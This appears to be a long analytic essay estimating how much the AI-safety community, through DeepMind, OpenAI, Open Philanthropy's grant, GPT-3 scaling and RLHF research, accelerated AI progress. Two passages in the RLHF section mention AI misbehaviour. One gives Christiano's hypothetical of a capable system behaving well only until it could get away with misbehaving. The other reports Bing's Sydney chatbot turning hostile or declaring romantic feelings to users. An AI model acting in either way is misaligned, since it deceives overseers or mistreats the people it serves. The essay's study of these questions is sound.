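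DeepMind's safety board may also have helped produce a rival, OpenAI. The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby on a meeting of the board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk attended with the investor Reid Hoffman, listened to DeepMind's plans and, as Hassabis saw it, used what he had heard to double-cross him by starting OpenAI. However, this account comes mostly from Hassabis, who felt betrayed, and Altman had pitched his project to Musk without any help from the board.

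Other people who worried about AI tried to change OpenAI's plans. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in court documents warned Musk that releasing AI research openly might increase the risk, and sent him an essay on the subject from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. The exchange is direct evidence that the early field's arguments reached the founders within weeks of the launch and that the founders took them seriously enough to plan for more secrecy later, but not that those arguments had led them to start the company.

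OpenAI's founders used their mission to recruit. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talented people, and the draft acknowledged that the pay was low. By February 2016, members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, while Brockman reported that one of them had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. A lab with the same salaries and no public purpose would have struggled to hire them. But the early field can take only part of the credit or blame for the mission's appeal, because in the announcement the founders promised to benefit humanity and avoid concentrating power, and said little about extinction.

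If nobody had spread concern about AI risk before 2015, somebody would probably still have set up a well-funded competitor to Google, perhaps a few years later. It is much less likely that Musk and Altman would have founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. The competitor might have been an ordinary company with no safety board and no promise to share the benefits. It is unclear how much OpenAI's absence would have slowed AI, because Google and Facebook were already spending heavily on research.

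Musk had doubts early on. In April 2016 he asked the head of Nvidia for one of its first new supercomputers, and described OpenAI as an attempt to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". In July 2026 he said founding OpenAI and the later split that produced Anthropic had sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He now owns a competing lab, so he has an interest in presenting OpenAI as a good idea that went wrong.

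### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman posted that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky got many of "us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post. Critics of the early field often quote it because it appears to be an admission by the person best placed to know.

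Altman's statement is weak evidence. He wrote it during a public quarrel with Yudkowsky, who had been saying for years that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed. Telling such a critic that he did more than anyone to bring about AGI is an effective insult, whether or not it is true. Altman also had an interest in making the claim, because it shifts some of the responsibility for speeding up AI from the head of a leading lab to the lab's best-known opponent. He didn't say what Yudkowsky had said or written that affected the decision, or when.

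Altman had no first-hand knowledge of how DeepMind found Thiel, but Mallaby's account supports that part of the post. He did know why he started OpenAI, but his 2015 emails give Google and the danger of AI as reasons and don't mention Yudkowsky. In December 2022 Yudkowsky said that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met, so the influence could only have come through his writing or through other people. His essays probably helped create an audience, including Altman, that took AGI seriously. Without them, Altman might have learned the same ideas from Bostrom's book, or come to them later.

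### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

OpenAI had existed for more than a year when Open Philanthropy gave it money, so the grant can't have caused its founding. It could, however, have helped the young organisation survive, grow or gain respect. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it would pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

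The foundation wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading labs that were openly trying to build transformative AI, and wanted a close relationship with one of them. It argued that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, serious study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

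The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. OpenAI had first asked only about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with the larger proposal. The people who made the decision were unusually close to the people who would receive the money, though none of this shows that the decision was wrong.

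Ben Hoffman (2017) made the main early criticism of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, the lab must be getting something else from the deal, namely a respected funder's support for its claim to be working on AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

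The money was less trivial than he supposed. OpenAI launched with talk of $1 billion in commitments, but as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2024). Open Philanthropy's share was probably about a fifth of the total. The timing also mattered, because in August 2017 Musk stopped his usual payments of $5 million a quarter while the founders argued over control. The grant would have covered about half of what he withheld.

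Moskovitz, who had an interest in defending the grant, later put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". His best guess was that without the grant, the lab would have run short of money sooner, and so created its for-profit arm and raised outside investment before 2019. The original donors might also have given more. If he is right, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's move to for-profit funding.

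That is plausible but not certain. Frontier research is unpredictable, and the $30 million paid for experiments that a poorer lab might have skipped. With fewer results to show, OpenAI might have had to accept less money or worse terms from its first investors. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, far more than the grant provided.

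The criticism that the grant made OpenAI respectable doesn't depend on the size of the budget. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of work on AI risk, and its support signalled to young researchers worried about AI risk that OpenAI was a reasonable place to work. It may also have made other organisations more reluctant to criticise the lab. Both effects are likely, but nobody has measured either. If the grant did serious harm, it probably did so through these effects rather than by paying for computers.

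Defenders say that the grant bought influence over governance. Karnofsky has since argued that the main benefit was a part in OpenAI's early decisions. He was one of a handful of directors when Musk left the board in 2018, as OpenAI announced at the time, so he had a real vote. How he used it is mostly confidential. In a September 2017 email in Field's list, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis wrote that Altman had told her Karnofsky was annoyed by plans to make OpenAI a for-profit company and might offer more money if it stayed a non-profit. This account is third-hand, but it fits the foundation's stated aims.

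Without the grant, OpenAI would still have existed and would probably have found other money, perhaps after a year or two on a smaller budget. It would have lacked a director whose job was to press for safety, unless its other backers had chosen one. It is hard to say whether he changed much. OpenAI dropped the 2017 plan for a for-profit company, but Musk had also threatened to stop funding it unless it remained a non-profit. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 anyway, before the three-year grant ended.

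## Would deep learning have advanced as fast after 2012 without them?

Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, trains large networks of simple computing units on examples instead of giving a computer rules to follow. It took over AI research after 2012 with almost no help from AI risk advocates. Their influence is clearer a few years later, when people with ties to the early field pushed OpenAI to train a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. How much this sped AI up depends on how long other companies would have waited to try the same thing.

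### The boom that began in 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in a yearly contest to recognise objects in photographs. It got about 15% of the pictures wrong, against 26% for the runner-up. The idea of a layered network was decades old, but graphics chips, which Nvidia sold mainly to gamers, had become fast enough to train a large one, and a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had collected and labelled millions of images for it to learn from. Krizhevsky used two gaming cards, and the team did not need funding from a donor who believed in superintelligence.

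A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang*, a 2020 LessWrong post, pointed out that this closely fits a forecast the roboticist Hans Moravec made in about 1998. Moravec assumed that nobody would give AI researchers a supercomputer until AI had proved itself, so progress would have to wait until a graduate student could afford the hardware. If chip prices mostly determine when each advance happens, advocates can't have changed the timing very much.

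Large companies reacted quickly to AlexNet. Google had already started Google Brain in 2011, according to *Timeline of large language models*. In December 2012 Hinton and his two students auctioned their new company, which had no products and no other staff. The journalist Cade Metz reports that Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for it, and that Google won with $44 million. DeepMind was the only bidder with roots in the early AI risk field, and it soon dropped out. A year later Facebook opened its own AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover.

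In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the Transformer, the network design behind almost every large language model since. It processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another, which suits graphics chips well. Its inventors were trying to improve machine translation.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It also estimated that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Together, the two trends were equivalent to computing power growing more than tenfold a year. These figures include models that DeepMind and OpenAI trained, so they don't measure how fast deep learning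 would have advanced without the early field. But the growth began before OpenAI existed, and most of the money behind it came from companies that wanted better search, advertising and translation.

The rise of deep learning up to 2017 would have happened without AI risk advocates. If critics are right that the AI risk field lost the world a lot of time, most of that loss must have come from what companies did with the Transformer.

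### The large bet on language models

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Nvidia introduced a model with 8 billion that September, and Microsoft followed with 17 billion in February 2020. According to a commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang*, Google Brain needed only half a year to build T5, which was eight times the size of GPT-2.

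None of these companies was trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a defender can say the whole industry was already scaling up. If the largest models had kept growing at that pace, about elevenfold in a year, someone would have reached 175 billion parameters in early 2021. OpenAI published GPT-3, which had that many, in May 2020, so by this rough estimate it was less than a year ahead. However, one year of growth is a poor basis for a trend, and the other companies weren't acting independently of OpenAI. Nvidia based its model heavily on GPT-2, as Ben Cottier notes in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022).

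OpenAI's reason for making such a big jump was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or the computing power spent on it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

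L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, because 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. Going from the size of GPT-2 to that of GPT-3 takes almost seven doublings and should cut the loss by about 30%. Similar equations hold for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that the best way to use ten times as much computing power was to make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data.

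A gain of five per cent per doubling is modest, but the law was useful because it was so regular. The trend in model size held over six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of levelling off. GPT-3 was still a gamble, because it was more than a hundred times larger than any model in the study and nobody knew which practical abilities a lower loss would bring. The researchers also warned that the trend had to flatten eventually.

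Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and according to the paper, Dario Amodei guided it throughout. All three later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei also persuaded OpenAI to use its new supercomputer on a single model instead of scaling up gradually. According to the account henryaj quotes, OpenAI had already built something modestly larger than GPT-2. It would therefore probably have reached the size of GPT-3 without Amodei, but later.

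The belief in scale did not come only from the early AI risk field. Sutskever had seen scale work with AlexNet, years before he helped to start OpenAI. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors in several tasks, including language modelling, fell along similar predictable curves as training data grew. Baidu had therefore found much of the pattern, but it did not build a GPT-3, though it could have afforded one. This suggests that, without the early field, someone was more likely to discover the pattern than to spend millions of dollars acting on it.

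In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI closely, gives an outsider's explanation of why other labs held back from training very large networks. Gwern argues that Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea, while DeepMind expected to build AGI by imitating the brain's parts one at a time, many of which still had to be invented. Only OpenAI's leaders believed that a plain network would keep improving if they made it large enough. Even Gwern was surprised that GPT-3 did not run into diminishing returns. If Gwern is right, other labs might not have attempted a model on that scale for years.

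In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot that, according to Cottier, took about a third as much computing power to train as GPT-3. Google was therefore not far behind OpenAI in what it was prepared to spend, but it was much more reluctant to let people use the results. It kept Meena from the public, did much the same with a stronger successor called LaMDA, and opened a chatbot to general use only in March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, the world might have had capable language models not much later, but with far fewer people aware of them and less investment as a result.

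### How long others took to match GPT-3

One way to test these arguments is to measure how quickly other developers caught up. Cottier did this in 2022 for the think tank Rethink Priorities, using case studies of nine models and conversations with about 30 experts. His summary, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, warns that many of the conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence, but its dates are fairly solid.

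DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Naver, a South Korean internet firm, was the first company to announce a comparable model, in May 2021. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, after 23 months.

DeepMind's is the shortest, but it is weak evidence that others would soon have done the same without the early field, because the early field had helped DeepMind get started. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, also told Cottier that colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, partly for use in alignment research. The most likely substitute for OpenAI's safety-minded researchers was therefore another group with safety in mind, which is the pattern Ngo complained about. Naver had no such background, so it is a better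 guide to what an ordinary company could do, although it had GPT-3 to learn from.

Meta's 23 months are a poor measure of how hard the job was, because the project itself took only 78 days, including 33 days of training. Meta also had an easier task than OpenAI, because its final training run cost about $1.7 million, by Rethink Priorities' estimate, compared with $12 million for GPT-3.

The study's most important finding is that Google and DeepMind already had enough engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but didn't know how useful it would be, or how predictably it would improve with size, until OpenAI showed them. Irving said that GPT-3 added "an organizational push" to DeepMind's work. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought that somebody would inevitably have reached the same scale, but couldn't guess when, because she didn't know whether Google would have made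 it a priority.

The time that others took to catch up is therefore a lower bound on the delay in a world where OpenAI had shown them nothing. Suppose a company needs seven months to build a very large model, but would first need two years to convince itself that the model was worth the money. If a rival demonstrates one, the company can skip the two years and catch up in seven months. Without the demonstration it would take 31 months, so the catch-up time understates the delay by two years.

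The bound isn't perfect, since a demonstration can slow down a competitor that has a similar model ready but holds it back to add something new and avoid looking like an imitator. Cottier thought this unlikely, because no comparable model appeared in the following six months. People at OpenAI did worry that someone would publish first, though he could not tell whether they had good reason to.

His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He uses the same figure for how long anyone else would have taken to build such a model if OpenAI had published nothing. That second estimate looks too low, because DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3 appeared, even with GPT-3 speeding up its work. If DeepMind would otherwise have been six months slower, a model of that quality would have arrived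 about 13 months after GPT-3, with a 90% range of eight to 25 months.

Cottier also asked when experts would have expected GPT-3, given what they knew just before it came out. He combined three answers:

- Extending the average growth in training compute gave a date 25 months later than the real one. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- Allowing for the fact that leading models often used about ten times more computing power than the average gave a date only two months later. He gave this a weight of 50%.
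- A researcher at an AI safety lab remarked that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. He gave this a weight of 20%.

The weighted average is 11 months, with a 90% range of five to 17. This is close to the 13 months above, but the two figures aren't independent, because Cottier started from the 11 months when making his guess about Google and DeepMind. The answers behind the average also differ widely. Someone who trusted only the second would say that GPT-3 arrived only slightly earlier than it otherwise would have. Cottier thinks OpenAI got there first mainly because it was willing to pay for the computing power.

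Interviews from 2022 are also vulnerable to hindsight bias. Gwern writes in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that researchers who had not expected GPT-3 were claiming half a year later that they had predicted it all along. A year and a half after that, many found it boringly obvious that a larger model would be better. People interviewed in 2022 were therefore probably too ready to say that someone else would soon have built GPT-3.

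Falling costs would have limited the delay. Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost a seventh as much as the original, partly because it used newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Some of the remaining savings came from published methods and free software, which might have taken longer to appear without GPT-3. Even so, a company that refused to risk $12 million on a doubtful experiment in 2020 might well have risked $2 million or $3 million by 2023. One to three years therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the delay for a model like GPT-3. A delay closer to one year is more likely if DeepMind would still have existed, or if OpenAI's researchers would have done the same work at Google.

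### How far open models trail now

Today's gap between leaders and followers is much shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a May 2026 comparison by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January, the open models had trailed by four months on average, or eight points on Epoch's index of general capability. In April, for instance, Epoch scored Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at about 152 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at about 159. Epoch had earlier measured a lag of three months.

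The real gap is probably wider. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared results on public tests with those on private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. The newsletter Interconnects adds that such indices test models in simple, standard set-ups and leave out the specialised coding tools that developers train them to use.

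The lag also varies with the kind of advance. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*. But DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released a capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI previewed its first, though it didn't fully catch up. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Once OpenAI had shown this worked, others could copy the general approach fairly quickly.

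Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies that owe little to the early field's donors and recruiters. This is good evidence that the race would now continue even if every lab with ties to the field closed. It is much weaker evidence that the same was true in 2019. Followers today know that making models larger works, have investors who know it too, and can train on text that the leading models produce. Even with all this help, they are four months behind. Without a leader to follow, they would have been slower, though they might also have had some of the staff, chips and money that went to the leaders.

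### Estimates of the total speed-up

Cottier's figures cover one model and its followers. The few estimates of the total effect come mostly from the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, the 2023 post in which Habryka and Pace said their circle had a large effect on AI timelines. One commenter asked how large an effect they meant. He had the impression that they suspected more than a decade, while he was thinking of roughly six to 48 months.

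He could see how the early field had sped up AI progress. Worry about alignment gave companies such as DeepMind an early start. Because these companies openly aimed at AGI, they made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general-purpose models, which would otherwise have looked foolish. Their spending created demand for better chips and algorithms sooner.

But he argued that this changed when serious work started much more than when it would finish. The video game industry and others would have kept improving chips anyway, and as computing became cheaper, more people could have afforded to try a large model, until one of them persuaded investors. Latecomers with better chips would then have made the easy advances faster. Even if the field had given AGI research a ten-year head start, he expected a world without the field to reach AGI less than four years after ours.

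His argument depends on progress having come mainly from hardware and trial and error, with few discoveries that had to be made in sequence. The history since 2012 partly supports him. Graphics chips came first, and several other network designs might have worked in place of the Transformer. But he may underrate how much spending on AI has funded recent chips. If chips had been sold mainly for games and ordinary business software for longer, those suited to AI would have improved more slowly, and the latecomers would have had less of an advantage.

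Replies on the forum gave higher estimates. One participant, who was very angry about what had happened, put the speed-up at around five years, averaged over the possibilities. Another was surprised that people thought it was "only ~5 years" and had assumed they meant 10 to 40. A third gave a probability of about 3% that people close to the rationality community had brought AGI forward by more than a decade. That person did not think AGI arriving soon was particularly overdetermined, but expected that within ten years computing would become cheap enough for someone to try today's methods.

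| Estimate | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (90% range 1–18), from Cottier | How much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind | Interviews, compute trends and judgement |
| 11 months (90% range 5–17), from Cottier | How early GPT-3 arrived | Compute trends and one researcher's remark |
| 6 to 48 months | The early field's total effect on AGI | An argument about cheaper chips and faster catching up |
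| About 5 years | The same total effect | No stated calculation |
| 10 to 40 years | What one participant thought others believed | An impression, with no argument |

The highest range, a speed-up of more than ten years, deserves very little weight. Anyone defending it would have to explain why Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Facebook, which all had the Transformer by 2017 and were buying better chips every year, would not have tried a very large language model before about 2030. Nobody in the discussion explained this. Another participant listed researchers who would have worked on AI whether or not LessWrong existed, including Hinton, LeCun, Sutskever and Hassabis.

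A five-year speedup is harder to dismiss. The field might have sped up AI by two years through DeepMind's early start and two more through GPT-3, with ChatGPT and later models adding to the total. But these gains would probably have overlapped. A company that was behind in 2012 could have caught up by 2020 by hiring trained people and copying published methods. Adding up the time saved at each step therefore overstates the total unless each step had to wait for the one before it.

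A very small figure is also hard to defend. It would mean that another company was about to make the same bet on scale, but Cottier found that the two best-equipped candidates had not yet seen how well it would work. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier, and that both labs waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. The delays recovered some of the lost time, but probably not most of it.

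The evidence fits a total speed-up of one to four years better than a much shorter or longer one. This estimate includes the labs' effect as well as the field's, and the field's own share may be smaller. OpenAI was also founded out of fear of Google, and its belief in scale came partly from AlexNet and Baidu. If an ordinary competitor to Google would have hired Sutskever and made the same bet on scale by 2021, much of the speed-up would have happened without any early warnings about AI.

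## How much did safety researchers' work on human feedback speed AI up?

Besides scaling, the main technical advance critics trace to safety researchers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. OpenAI researchers who were worried about advanced AI developed the method for language models, and the company later used it to make ChatGPT. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments, and the two exchanged estimates in dollars and weeks, something few others in this debate have done.

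### How human feedback changes a model

Huyen (2023) calls a language model a "completion machine", and a model that has only learned to continue text is awkward to use. If someone types a question, it may respond with more questions, because on the web one question often follows another. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
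2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these rankings.
3. The model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

In the usual version of step 2, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

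P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. The reward model is only a rough substitute for human judgement, so engineers usually add a penalty in step 3 that keeps the language model close to its supervised version. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd answers that score well but people would dislike.

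Imitation shows a model only good answers, while reinforcement learning also makes the model's own bad answers less likely, including kinds of mistakes that nobody would think to cover in written examples. Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about how much adding reinforcement learning contributed to ChatGPT's success.

### Why safety researchers worked on it

Christiano had argued since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions by their likely consequences, and to train the system to choose highly rated actions. He contrasted this with trying to write human values down as a formula. He expected the simple version to eventually fail, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He wanted to work on remedies, but before 2017 most machine learning researchers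 he spoke to thought that training on expensive human ratings was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail later.

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with artificial feedback from a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The first project went surprisingly well. The team also tried applying the method to language models that year, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, was more convinced that language models were the right place to study alignment, and in 2018 he started a larger team that finished its first project the next year. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

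He claims the work had several benefits. Researchers can study how human feedback fails only once someone has made it work, and few people will worry about a speculative flaw in a method nobody uses. More ambitious proposals need the same techniques. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question that would otherwise be too hard. Building the simpler method also taught safety researchers how to turn theory into working systems.

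These benefits are real, but they came later than Christiano had hoped. He expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considers this the best argument against his work's impact, because safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked on smaller models.

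### Christiano's few days

In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his own work had sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten. He also thought that losing a week because the public woke up to AI sooner was not a major harm, partly because so little work to reduce the risk was happening each week in 2018.

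The estimate covers only Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models. Judging the early field also requires counting the work of Irving, Amodei and the rest of the team. As an illustration, if ten people had each contributed as much as Christiano, and their contributions had added up, the total speedup would be about 40 days. That is probably too high, because colleagues on one project often speed up the same result.

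Christiano's main defence was that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitation worked nearly as well and that developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder tricks. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then others would have had good reasons to develop it. He also thought it unwise to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public would resent taxes more. He added that a delay might build up an overhang.

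### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so he was baffled that anyone could call it unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

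Christiano thought $10 billion was far too much, and that Habryka was crediting separate events with more influence than they could have had in total. Habryka then explained that he had guessed total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and thought it could vary by about half from year to year, depending on the market and on which products took off. He attributed half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. ChatGPT's $10 billion was therefore 8% to 20% of the products' share, which he thought was reasonable for the biggest AI product in years, though he suspected it might be too low.

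ChatGPT's growth supported Habryka's view. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, and said they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw the news. But its rapid growth doesn't show that it caused most of the investment that followed, because investors may also have been reacting to other models, including ones they had seen in private.

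### From dollars to weeks

Christiano and Habryka disagreed much less once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. By that definition, an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of the total, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. He guessed that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. For the ChatGPT release as a whole, he estimated one to four weeks.

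A rough calculation supports the conversion. If progress were proportional to spending, spending 2% to 5% more for one year would add one to two and a half weeks of progress. Doubling spending usually yields less than double the progress, so the true effect of one year's increase should be smaller, as Christiano said.

Habryka replied that much of the money would go directly towards AGI, so he guessed it would do three to five times as much harm as average AI spending. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives three to ten weeks. Habryka's own estimate was higher, at eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would attract more investment and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

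| Whose estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2% to 5% rise in AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Arithmetic | The same rise in investment, with Habryka's multiplier | 3–10 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Arithmetic | RLHF's share, at half of Habryka's figure | 4–8 weeks |

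Habryka gave half as a minimum, so the figure in the last row could be higher. Christiano would put RLHF's share of his own estimate of one to four weeks much lower, because he thought supervised training would have had a very similar effect.

The total for AI investment is uncertain too. One commenter thought Habryka's figure was inflated and guessed that the large companies would spend about $50 billion in 2023. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7%. At Christiano's rate of roughly half a week per percentage point, that is about three weeks. Applying Habryka's full multiplier to this higher figure would be wrong, because the multiplier partly corrects for the broad definition of AI investment that made the original percentage so small.

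### Would supervised training have done as well?

Two OpenAI models allow a fairly direct comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. It released text-davinci-003 in November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences.

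Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested 002 and 003 on labeling 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt included four worked examples, 002 got 91.6% right and 003 got 87.2%, a gap of 11 reviews that could easily be chance. When the prompt included no examples, 003 was more than 30% more accurate. Human judges also preferred 003's explanations about 75% of the time in a sample of 100, even though 002 was given a worked example and 003 was not. But 003 was wordy, and its summaries were about 65% longer than 002's.

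The gain from 003 was therefore large for people who simply asked a question and small for those who knew how to write a careful prompt. Most people who tried ChatGPT simply asked questions, so the test supports Habryka more than the word "modest" suggests. However, Scale had an interest in the result because it supplied the human feedback for 003, and OpenAI may have changed more than the final training step between the two models.

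The comparison also leaves out some of what human feedback contributed, because both models used human ratings and only 003 added reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained 002 partly on model outputs that people had rated seven out of seven. Without any work on human feedback, the supervised model might therefore have been worse than 002.

In 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, whose reinforcement learning team developed ChatGPT, according to an interview by Manke, whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning an OpenAI model. Schulman thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. He said several rounds, with people correcting the model's own outputs each time, "could have gotten pretty close", but that this would have been "non-trivial" and a bit more like reinforcement learning. His answer supports Christiano's view that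 a substitute existed, though it would have taken more work than Christiano implied.

Schulman also thought the chat format mattered. The people who rated answers had an intuition for how a helpful robot should talk, but had been confused when asked to "complete this text in a helpful way". The format made it easier to give the model a consistent personality and sensible behaviour. Christiano had likewise credited ChatGPT's success to its being a free assistant that anyone could use, when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. A commenter who had run small Turing tests on 002 disagreed, because they had found ChatGPT much better at conversation on the day it came out.

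Habryka found further evidence in the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, sometimes turned hostile or declared romantic feelings. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had taken an early version of GPT-4 and hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample conversations without RLHF. Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that this matched some of his own suspicions. Habryka argued that, if Gwern was right, Sydney showed what the next-best alternative to RLHF produced, and that the result was "economically unviable".

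Microsoft later confirmed that Bing used GPT-4, but the evidence about how it trained the model is mostly indirect. A Microsoft manager described the safety work at length without mentioning reinforcement learning, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. Even if Microsoft did skip RLHF, Sydney is a poor test of how a chatbot would behave without it, because Microsoft was rushing to release Sydney before Google's chatbot and fed live search results into the conversation, including posts about Sydney's own strange behaviour. One participant in the thread noted that Sydney often repeated itself, unlike 002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which had used RLHF. This suggests that Sydney's supervised training was poor. Habryka accepted that the data might be to blame, but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still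 leave far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

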